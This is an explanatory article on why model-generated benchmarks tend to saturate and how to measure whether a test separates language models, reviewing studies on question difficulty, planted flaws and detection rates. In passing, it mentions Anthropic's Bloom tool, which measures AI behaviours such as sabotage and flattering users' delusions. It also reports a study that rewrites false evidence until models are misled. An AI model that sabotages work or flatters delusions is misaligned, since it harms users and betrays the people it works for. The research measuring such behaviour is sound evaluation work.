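# Why directly prompted benchmarks saturate, and how to measure whether a benchmark separates language models

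## What does it mean for a benchmark to separate models, and what is direct prompting?

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It typically consists of one or more sets of test data and a metric, which is a rule for turning a system's responses into a number. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that benchmarks also steer research, because a record score on a well-known one brings recognition. For a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, the data are usually questions, documents or cases, each called an item. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, a person or another language model, marks the model's response to every item. The score is most often the percentage of items the model got right. A panel is the group of models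 whose scores researchers compare on the same items.

A benchmark separates the models on a panel when its scores show real differences in their ability. This property is usually called discriminative power. It requires spread, meaning that the scores must be some distance apart. If five models score 58, 66, 74, 83 and 91 percent, the range is 33 points and a reader can put the models in a plausible order. If all five score 98 percent, a reader cannot rank them, however much they differ. Spread alone is not enough, because scores can also differ through luck or faulty items.

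The same models can get widely varying scores on one test and similar scores on another. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 40 sets of 50 model-written requests, built for work activities from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The models' scores varied most on "Provide technical guidance to other personnel" and least on activities that involve keeping records or verifying things. Because the models were the same throughout, the difference in spread came from the requests, or partly from chance, since each set had only 50.

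### Direct prompting

Suppose a shop wants to know which language model is best at spotting false claims in customer reviews. An engineer asks a language model, in one request, to write 200 product reviews, put one false claim in each, and note which claim is false. In one review, a buyer praises a kettle and adds that water boils at 70 °C at sea level. The engineer removes the notes, gives the reviews to several other models, and asks each model whether each review contains a false claim.

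Direct prompting means making test items by asking a language model for them in one plain request, with no search, no feedback from test results and no checking against other models. The model that writes the items is called the generator. False claims that the generator puts in the items on purpose are called planted flaws.

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied direct prompting under almost the same name. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a description of the ability to test and a difficulty level from 1 to 10, and asked it for multiple-choice questions with worked answers. They then built a more elaborate system, BenchMaker, in which the generator also attempts its own questions several times. The system includes the questions the generator answers least consistently in the next request, as examples to surpass. BenchMaker therefore doesn't meet the definition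 of direct prompting, because it uses feedback from test results.

The procedure of Wan and colleagues is not direct prompting either. When they simply asked a model for chatbot requests, it tended to return little more than rephrasings of the task description. They switched to a setup in which one model plays a worker, and an interviewer asks the worker for a chatbot request that saved nearly all the time a task takes. A more capable model checks that the request is realistic and answerable. If the request fails, the interviewer asks for one that saved somewhat less time, and keeps lowering the time saved until a request passes.

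Detection tasks like the review example need two numbers. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that a model flags. A model that flags 190 of the 200 flawed reviews has a detection rate of 95 percent. But a model that flagged every review would reach 100 percent, so the engineer also needs reviews without flaws. The false-alarm rate is the share of these sound items that the model flags.

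Suppose the engineer adds 200 sound reviews. One model flags 196 of the flawed reviews and 60 of the sound ones, for a detection rate of 98 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent. Another flags 190 flawed reviews and 4 sound ones, for rates of 95 percent and 2 percent. The first model has the higher detection rate, but a shop that relied on it would hold up 30 percent of its sound reviews.

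Anthropic faced the same issue when it tested whether its Claude models search the web at the right moments. Its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, warns that developers who test only the cases where a model should search may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore also wrote questions that the model should answer from memory.

### Three uses of a benchmark

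Whether a lack of spread matters depends on what the score is for. If the shop wants to rank several models and buy the best, it needs spread across the panel. If it wants to track progress by checking whether this year's version of a model beats last year's, it needs spread between successive versions. If it only wants to check that a model meets a minimum before using it, such as a detection rate of 95 percent, it doesn't need spread, because the candidates can all score 98 percent and pass.

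Educational testers had this argument decades before language models existed. The testing specialist James Popham describes it in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the American educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. The military had few places to fill and wanted the best applicants, so examiners interpreted each score by comparing it with earlier trainees' scores. This is a norm-referenced reading, and it worked because the earlier scores were well spread out.

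Glaser later turned to a teaching method whose designers kept revising the lessons until practically every student learned the material. Because the teaching had worked, scores bunched at the top of the scale and comparisons between students became meaningless. In 1963 Glaser proposed a criterion-referenced interpretation, which compares a score with a defined body of knowledge instead of with other students' scores. For example, a student who correctly spells 90 percent of a representative sample from a word list has mastered about 90 percent of the list, however the rest of the class did. A school can also set a cutoff and call students who reach it proficient.

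Popham insists that these labels apply to how a score is read, never to the test itself. The same spelling test can support both readings, and so can the same set of reviews. So when a benchmark's scores bunch together, this rules out particular uses but doesn't by itself make the benchmark useless.

This defence has a limit. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, argued that scores on a criterion-referenced test must vary across the population the test was designed for, even if everyone in a particular sample gets the same score. In the shop's case, some model that it might plausibly consider has to be able to fail. If even a very weak model catches 98 percent of the false claims, the shop learns little from a model clearing the 95 percent bar. An engineer can easily check this by adding a weak model to the panel.

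Software teams now build separate tests for catching regressions and for measuring improvement. Anthropic's guide distinguishes regression evals, which check that a system can still do what it used to and should have a pass rate of nearly 100 percent, from capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate so there is room to improve. Once models have largely mastered a capability eval, teams can move it to the regression suite. A test at 100 percent still catches regressions, but it gives "no signal for improvement". Progress becomes hard to see even before a test reaches 100 percent, because only the hardest items remain unsolved and a large gain in ability raises the score very little.

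### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling, the highest score the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. The definition of saturation does not mention human performance, and a test can still separate models that score higher than humans.

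The ceiling is often below 100 percent, and Ott and colleagues give mislabelled items as one reason. Suppose that in 6 of the 200 reviews, the generator mistakenly recorded a true claim as false. A detector that makes no errors would not flag those six claims, so it would score 97 percent. A model that scores 99 percent has flagged some of those true claims as false.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, is a well-known case of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have scored above 90 on it, which makes it less useful for telling the best ones apart. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score. According to the paper, a missing score does not prove saturation, because developers may leave one out for reasons of cost or strategy.

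Scores can also bunch together below the top of the scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives examples from tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Models score between 60 and 90 percent on tests in these areas, and on some tests as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models. The lower scores in that range look like stagnation, unless the tests contain so many bad items that the highest achievable score is also that low.

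Stagnation and saturation call for different responses. A stagnated benchmark has room above the top score, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the paper by Akhtar and colleagues, gives the first version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can resolve. A saturated benchmark has no such room, so anyone who wants to keep ranking models needs harder items or a different test.

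In practice, saturation and stagnation are difficult to tell apart because reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. However, their index measures how close together the top five scores are relative to the expected noise, and it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Some of the 29 could therefore be cases of stagnation. The older study by Ott and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They sorted 1,079 series of record scores in language and computer vision by shape, and in 378 of them the scores rose early and then hardly moved. This plateau can mean that scores have reached the ceiling, that the technology has stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

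Saturation can also be a good sign. If a test is valid and covers its subject well, scores near the ceiling mean that models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues see a problem only when scores have converged even though the models haven't mastered what the test was supposed to measure.

### Why generate test sets at all

Saturated benchmarks need replacing, and having people write test items is slow and expensive. Wan and colleagues estimated that their model-written requests for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from tasks that human workers supplied, cost more than $500,000. They reached the GDPval figure by multiplying 30 tasks per occupation by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage, which comes to $566,296 across 44 occupations. This leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, so the true cost is probably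 higher, and they rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium. Even if it were off several-fold, the gap would still be very large. They also concede that GDPval has the better data.

Yuan and colleagues report that BenchMaker costs half a cent and takes 0.38 minutes per item, including all its extra checks. At that rate, the shop's 200 reviews would cost a dollar and take about 76 minutes. Direct prompting should cost less and take less time because it skips the checks.

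Speed also matters for more elaborate tests. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that takes a description of a behaviour, such as sabotage or flattering a user's delusions, and writes scenarios to measure how often a model shows it. Anthropic's researchers devised, refined and generated four such sets of scenarios in a few days.

Prompting a model to write the items also makes them easier to replace. Once a benchmark is public, its items can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Some benchmarks counter it by releasing new questions at intervals, but they depend on people to curate them. *CoEval* (2026) is one of several systems that generate new items on demand instead, and Bloom produces different scenarios on every run. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) goes further and treats test-writing as an ability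 in its own right. Several models each design a test, and a panel of models then answers the items.

Generation can also supply items where no real ones exist. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations and found enough usable requests for only 143 of the 2,087 work activities in the government's catalogue. They used model-written requests to cover every activity.

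### The problem

Suppose that every model on the shop's panel catches between 97 and 99 percent of the false claims. On 200 reviews, that is between 194 and 198, a difference of four reviews between the best model and the worst. A second run, or the correction of a few mislabelled reviews, could reverse the order. The set is enough to confirm that each model catches more than 95 percent of the false claims, but not to rank the models, and a much better model released next year could beat the current best by two reviews at most. The scores also don't show whether the models have become very good at spotting false claims or the generator wrote false claims that almost any model would catch. There is some reason to suspect the generator, because Gill and colleagues, whose work *SHELF* (2026) cites as a warning, had models rewrite two reading-comprehension tests and found the new versions valid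 but easier than the human-written originals.

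## Do directly prompted test sets come out too easy?

A model-written test set can be easier than a human-written one and still separate models well, unless it is so easy that it saturates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often model-written sets saturate, some using ordinary questions and others using detection tasks. Few of these studies used direct prompting in the strict sense, so it matters how each team produced its items.

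### Ordinary questions

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) to rebuild parts of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. CondaQA's writers then edited the passage so that only the car survived, which changes the answer from yes to no. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures from different parts of a passage.

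Getting usable questions took many rounds of prompt revision. The researchers began with the instructions given to the original human writers, which worked poorly. Then they wrote prompts from scratch, which gave 6 valid questions out of 16 for CondaQA and 4 out of 16 for DROP. Next, they had the model write eight questions per passage, ran these through filters (further model calls that each checked a rule), and kept the first question that passed. One author read 16 outputs for every promising prompt before the team adjusted it again. Describing nine kinds of numerical reasoning in the prompt improved the DROP questions, but a similar addition made the CondaQA questions much worse. In the final, larger samples, 72.8 percent of the CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the DROP questions were valid.

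Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and human items and chose the ones that followed the tests' rules better. Overall, they slightly preferred the generated items. For CondaQA edits that reword a negation, they preferred the generated version 32.3 percent of the time and the human version 19.3 percent, and called the rest ties. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step to a question, they preferred the human version, by 34.4 to 18.8 percent, but this preference reverses if we count only generated items that both the reader and one of the authors judged valid. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simple and followed the rules closely, while the human writers had followed them more loosely. A careful reader checking these items for quality would therefore have had little reason to suspect a problem.

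The researchers removed invalid items and kept only generated questions on which at least two of three paid readers agreed about the answer. The problem appeared when five models took both versions. In the table, the CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

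| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. The average rose from 74 to 81 on CondaQA and from 61 to 82 on DROP. The gap between the best and worst models shrank by about 30 percent on both, from 11.2 to 7.8 points on CondaQA and from 23.8 to 16.3 on DROP. Even so, neither generated set is close to saturated.

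The spread between models didn't shrink when Gill and colleagues used a stricter score, which counts how often a model answers a question correctly for every edited version of the passage. On CondaQA, the models ranged from 37.2 to 51.2 percent on the human version and from 36.4 to 52.3 percent on the generated one. Llama 3.3 fell from first place on the human version, with 51.2 percent, to last on the generated one, with 36.4 percent.

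The five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. But the generated CondaQA set had only 59 questions for this score, and GPT-4o's lead over third-place Llama 3.3 amounts to less than two questions, so chance could account for much of the change in ranking.

The DROP gap may also be inflated, because the human-written questions in the comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP's full test set, about the same as its score on the generated questions. DROP's original writers also had to write questions that BiDAF, an older reading model, could not answer, while Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo. The 7-point gap on CondaQA is probably a better estimate of how much easier the generated questions were.

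With its filters and rewritten prompts, this procedure was closer to a small annotation project than to direct prompting. A single plain request would surely have produced more invalid questions, but nobody measured how hard the valid ones would have been, and they might have been harder. Gill and colleagues wonder whether breaking the task into small checked steps made the questions more valid but also easier.

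Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, used a method closer to a plain request. Their program splits a document into sections and asks a model which topics in each section would make difficult questions. It then asks the same model to write one difficult question per topic, with the answer. The program doesn't use test results to write the questions. They ran it with 13 generators on passages from 12 existing question sets, so they could compare each generated set with human-written questions about the same passages.

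The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. On the multiple-choice set written by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, every model scored near 100 percent. These scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.28 with those on the human questions, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. The order of the models matched somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the set written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the two correlations were 0.82 and 0.92. Using OpenAI's stronger, full-size GPT-4.1 instead of the mini version helped only partly, raising the correlations to 0.58 and 0.80.

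Two questions about antibiotics show the difference. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a long question asking how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, speeds up bacterial resistance and what this means for global health. One wrong option is that use in livestock has no significant effect, and another is that access to antibiotics prevents resistance. Both contradict the question. A third describes what happens when farmers use fewer antibiotics, which isn't what the question is about. A test-taker can therefore find the right answer without knowing any biology. Llama 4 Maverick's question on the same topic was much shorter, and each of its four options was a mechanism that a non-specialist might well believe.

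Majurski and Matuszek suspect that overlong questions inflate the scores by giving the model being tested extra detail that helps it answer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in the study by Gill and colleagues the generated questions were easier than the human ones despite being shorter, with an average of 18 words compared with 27.

Most of the human questions came without wrong options and made no sense without their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them and supplied the options. This could have favoured the questions that Maverick generated. The researchers repeated the comparison on some of the question sets, using two other models to rewrite the human questions, and the ranking from Maverick's questions still closely matched the ranking from the human ones, at 0.95 and 0.98.

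The method also worked on harder material. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used openly licensed textbooks to write questions on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. Models' scores on these questions correlated with their scores on MMLU-Pro itself (Pearson 0.78, rank 0.83). The researchers checked 120 of the questions by hand and found 111 with correct answers. But they don't yet consider the method suitable for testing the strongest models. When they generated multiple-choice questions from research papers, most models did well, and scores dropped sharply only for models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, which are tiny by current standards. A set like that can identify very weak models but does little to separate the rest.

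*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used the simplest prompting, with one plain prompt and, deliberately, no checks. It tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up passages in a document collection and have a language model write an answer from them. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four collections, two from Wikipedia and two from the documentation of the software company Pega. The researchers also had between 94 and 100 human questions for each collection.

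The systems consistently scored higher on the generated questions. One reason may be that people often ask vague questions. For example, one person asked how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. One of the generated questions was which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. The top-ranked search passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, while most of the human sets needed more.

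The two kinds of questions ranked systems more similarly when the systems differed in how they searched than when they used different language models. In one experiment, four systems differed only in their search, for example in how many passages they fetched, and the rankings mostly agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by their overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and 0.67 on two similar measures. The other experiment kept the search the same and changed the language model, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The rankings often disagreed, and on some measures they were partly reversed.

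This suggests that generated questions are a poor way to choose a language model, but the evidence is thin. With five systems, a single swapped pair changes tau by 0.2. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the human reference answers averaged four words while the generated ones were full sentences, so part of the disagreement may come from format. GPT-4o was also both the generator and one of the systems tested. Majurski and Matuszek got much better agreement with some of their generators, but their models were easier to rank because they ranged from very small to very large. Almost any reasonable test will place a 3-billion-parameter model below one with hundreds of billions.

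### Detection tasks

The difficulty of a detection task depends heavily on the flaw. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read real news articles and write 4,800 false claims based on them. They asked for a third of the claims to be easy to spot, a third moderately difficult and a third hard. Seven models (counting Qwen-turbo twice, with and without reasoning) then rated how much they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or less counted as catching the claim, which is generous because 3 is the middle of the scale.

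Given only the claims, GPT-5 caught 99.6 percent of the easy ones and 95.3 percent of the hard ones. The researchers then added false evidence. The baseline condition amounts to direct prompting: GPT-4.1 received only the claim and, in one request, wrote three social media comments hinting that it was true, which were used without refinement. For a claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone networks across Latin America, GPT-4.1 wrote one comment expressing surprise that eclipses could do this and predicting a day offline.

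The baseline evidence misled almost none of the models. With it, GPT-5 caught 99.9 percent of the easy claims, 99.6 percent of the medium ones and 99.0 percent of the hard ones. It caught more of the hard claims with this evidence than without any. After three rounds of rewriting the evidence, GPT-5 caught 63.0 percent of the same easy claims, 35.9 percent of the medium ones and 25.6 percent of the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model caught.

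| Model | Easy claims, first-draft evidence | Hard claims, first-draft evidence | Hard claims, evidence after three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.3 | 93.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.6 | 98.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.9 | 86.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 99.1 | 94.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 99.8 | 95.5 | 55.0 |

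The easy claims with first-draft evidence are saturated. Seven models score within 2 points of each other, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, is level with far stronger ones. The panel's scores span 13 points on the hard claims and 38 points on the rewritten evidence. So the same generator could produce, from the same claims, both a test that nearly every model passed and one that most models failed.

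It's less clear what the scores measure. Every claim in the set is false, so the set can't measure how often a model flags true claims as false. Without any evidence, Qwen2.5 32B caught 99.6 percent of the hard claims, more than GPT-5 did. It may be better at detecting false claims, or just more likely to call any claim false. The low scores after rewriting are also hard to interpret, because by then the evidence could include an invented segment on a real Chilean television channel, which a model with no way to look things up can't check.

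The study doesn't establish that real falsehoods are harder to catch than model-written ones either. Wan, Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 250 false claims from existing collections of real misinformation, and it caught 96.0 percent of them without added evidence. But they included only claims that GPT-4.1 could already identify as false, which would have removed many of the difficult ones.

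*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares planted and natural flaws more directly. The researchers took papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results, leaving research proposals. They labelled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as weak, based on the soundness scores the conference's reviewers had given the papers. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis.

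To plant the flaws, the researchers took 100 sound proposals and replaced the names of the datasets and the measures of success with ones from a different field, as if a plan to improve machine translation proposed to test it on chest X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 99 percent of the altered proposals, but it had also rejected 23 percent of the originals.

GPT-5.4 did much worse on the naturally weak proposals. It approved 35.4 percent of them, for a detection rate of 64.6 percent. Its false-alarm rate on the sound proposals was 25.4 percent, close to its rate in the swapped-dataset test, so a difference in strictness alone doesn't explain the drop in detection. The natural flaws were much harder for it to detect. An engineer who had tested GPT-5.4 only on the swapped datasets would have badly overestimated its ability as a reviewer.

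GPT-5.4 was also the best of the twelve models at rejecting weak proposals. Detection rates for natural flaws averaged 26.0 percent and spanned more than 60 points, with Llama 3.3 70B at only 2.0 percent. The researchers report the swapped-dataset test only for GPT-5.4, so we don't know whether the other models would all have scored near the ceiling.

Some of the gap comes from the labels. The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked some down for weak results that a proposal doesn't show. To check this, the researchers had 12 experts judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. GPT-5.4 rejected 73.4 percent of those the experts considered unsound. That is higher than 64.6 percent but about 26 points below its score on the planted flaws.

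This experiment supports the worry that planted flaws are too easy, but it doesn't test direct prompting, because the researchers chose the flaw themselves. They chose a severe one, and a model asked to damage a proposal might have chosen something subtler, such as leaving out an important comparison.

The same issue arises with hallucinations, a model's fluent but unsupported statements. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort hallucination detection benchmarks by where their errors come from. Natural benchmarks such as RAGTruth collect mistakes that models made while doing an ordinary task. Semi-natural ones provoke mistakes, as PsiloQA does by withholding the text that a model needs to answer. Synthetic ones such as FAVA-Bench insert errors deliberately. They warn that synthetic errors may carry traces of how they were made, and that a detector that works on them may not work on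 natural errors.

That is an argument rather than a measurement, and it doesn't imply that synthetic errors are always easier to detect. Comparing published scores on RAGTruth and FAVA-Bench can't settle the question, because the two benchmarks define errors and score detectors differently. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences and on the metric used with each. A fair test would have to keep the error definition, the unit of annotation and the metric fixed, and change only the source of the errors.

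### How general is the effect?

HALLMARK, a benchmark of false citations, provides evidence on the other side. Citations that a model had invented were harder to catch than mechanical alterations, so a flaw isn't easy to spot just because a model wrote it. This result fits with SoundnessBench, where a mechanical swap of datasets was also easy to catch. But invented citations may be a special case. Language models make up plausible references without being asked, so a reference invented on request is very close to a natural error. Models may be less able to invent a subtle flaw in an experiment.

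Results from question sets are also a reason for caution about assuming that directly prompted tests are generally too easy. Questions written by Llama 4 Maverick ranked models much as human-written questions did. Akhtar and colleagues found that fully synthetic benchmarks show little saturation so far, though these benchmarks are also young.

The best-supported claim is that model-written questions tend to be easier than human-written ones about the same material. The gap can be modest, as on CondaQA, which leaves plenty of room to rank models. Near-ceiling scores across a whole panel of models are a narrower finding. They occurred on GPT-4.1 mini's questions and on GPT-4.1's false claims, including those it supported with first-draft evidence, but a different generator or a few rounds of rewriting gave very different results. A directly prompted test set might therefore saturate.

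These results also go out of date quickly. The generators and the tested models in the question studies and in *The Facade of Truth* all date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models would probably score higher on the same items, which could push a set that averaged 81 percent in 2025 up to the ceiling. Today's generators might also write harder items, and none of these studies shows which change is larger. The evidence on detection has a more basic gap, because no study here asked a model in one plain request to plant flaws in sound documents, then compared the altered documents with naturally flawed ones of the same kind and reported both detection and false-alarm rates.

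## Why does asking a model for hard items so often yield easy ones?

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, found that questions models wrote to be hard were barely harder for students than those written to be easy. They had two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write multiple-choice questions from lecture material in sets of two easy, two medium and two hard. Students in two data science courses at Drexel University answered 311 of the questions in short quizzes, without seeing the difficulty labels. The rank correlation between a question's label and the share of students who got it wrong was 0.06, where 0 means no relation.

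No student made a mistake on about 70 percent of the questions. The labels therefore had little difficulty to predict, and they might do better on more demanding material. But a third of the questions the models wrote were supposed to be hard, so the shortage of difficult questions is itself the problem this section is about.

Questions labelled hard did look different from the others. They had longer wording and answer options, and more of them contained numbers. But students found questions with longer options slightly easier.

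There are several proposed explanations. Models may be poor judges of difficulty. They may write typical cases, or items that rely on knowledge all models share. Deliberately planted flaws may stand out from the surrounding text. Validity checks may remove the hardest items. A single request also gives the generator no information about what current models get wrong. Researchers have tested the first explanation far more thoroughly than the others.

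### How well models judge difficulty

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 questions from a college admission reading and writing test, each with a known difficulty of easy, medium or hard. They asked models to predict each question's difficulty from its text. The table shows how four models rated the 65 hard questions in the test set.

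| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The two newest models were the worst at judging question difficulty. GPT-5 didn't rate any question as hard, even those that were. GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.578, while GPT-5.4 reached only 0.197. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises mistaking hard for easy more than mistaking hard for medium.

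One explanation is the "curse of knowledge," in which a strong model finds nearly everything easy and can't tell what a weaker test-taker would get wrong. Some of the results fit this. GPT-5's kappa was 0.41 with minimal reasoning and about 0.2 with medium or high effort. In a separate run, asking it to judge as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43, although the same instruction made little difference for most other models.

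Wang and colleagues conclude that people should be careful about asking models for items of a chosen difficulty. But it isn't straightforward to infer how a model writes items from how it judges them. If a model that rates hard questions as easy applied the same standard when writing, its "hard" questions would be very hard for students, but in the Drexel classrooms they were easy. So underrating difficulty can't by itself explain the easy items. More likely, a model's estimates of difficulty are too weakly related to actual difficulty for it to write items at a chosen level.

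### How well models judge discrimination

A question that every model fails is as useless for ranking them as one that every model passes, so a benchmark needs more than difficulty. Educational testers therefore also measure item discrimination, often as the correlation between getting an item right and the total test score. A high value means that strong test-takers are much more likely than weak ones to get the item right.

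In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to predict this value for 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests, and compared the predictions with values from real test-takers. They ran each model four ways, with no assigned role and as a low-, medium- and high-proficiency test-taker, for 168 combinations of model and role.

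The best combination was GPT-5.5 in the low-proficiency role. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.152 with the real values across all questions, and 0.172 among questions at the same language level. These figures overstate its accuracy because the researchers chose it after seeing all 168 results. The median correlation within a level was 0.012, practically zero. Showing GPT-5.5 four worked examples helped it match the usual range of values but not rank questions within a level.

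*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to school mathematics problems. Four models saw pairs of problems and chose which one better distinguished strong students from weak ones. They were right 31.1 to 46.9 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the same models chose which problem was harder, they were right 63.7 to 68.6 percent of the time.

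Scores that far below chance suggest that the models consistently apply a mistaken rule. The researchers counted unreadable replies as wrong, which could explain some of the shortfall, but it can't easily explain why the models did worse when the two problems differed more in discrimination. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 38.3 percent on pairs with a small difference and 23.9 percent on pairs with a larger one.

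Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treat harder problems as more discriminating. The Cambridge data are consistent with this. Among the 19 models whose predictions ran in the wrong direction overall, predicted discrimination tended to rise with a question's difficulty and the length of its passage, but the harder questions actually discriminated less. An engineer who asks a model for questions that separate strong models from weak ones may therefore get long, complicated questions that don't separate them.

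### From students to models

All of these values come from human students, and different questions are hard for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from four exams and measured how hard each question was for them. The correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students ranged from 0.13 on a medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

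A model could be bad at predicting what students get wrong and still be good at predicting what other models get wrong. The studies of student difficulty don't rule this out. A generator that predicted student difficulty perfectly could also still write a test that saturates. For example, medical students struggle to remember thousands of facts, which is much less of an obstacle for a language model.

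Li and colleagues also checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. They paired questions a model had failed with questions it had answered correctly, and measured how often the failed question had the higher rating. Chance is 50 percent. The models averaged 56, and GPT-5 did best with 67. This is only indirect evidence about difficulty for models, because the researchers had asked for difficulty for students and had shown the models the correct answers. A model asked outright whether it would fail a question might do better.

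*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the skill a benchmark writer needs. A model must write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models, the solvers, will answer correctly. The model can first try four rounds of questions on both solvers and see summaries of their answers. Pratt and colleagues used two solvers because it is easy to write a question that is merely hard, such as one that asks for a secret number between one and a million.

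The best of the five question-writing models succeeded 44.9 percent of the time. Some of the solvers were so similar that few questions could separate them, so 100 percent was not a realistic expectation. Luck also affects the success rate, because if two equally able solvers each have an even chance on a question, exactly one will get it right about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded least often when both solvers were among the larger models, which are the ones people most want to rank. Direct prompting gives the generator even less information, since it involves no trial questions.

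### The other proposed causes

That lack of feedback is itself a cause of easy items. A generator's training data mostly predates the models on the panel, so without test results in the prompt, it has little basis for predicting where they fail. Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model wrote programming problems during training. A problem from the start of training was to square every number in a list. One from twenty steps later was to find the length of the longest stretch of a list without repeated elements. These are selected examples, and training changes the model itself, so they don't show what feedback would do inside a prompt. BenchMaker puts feedback in the prompt, but only from the generator's own answers.

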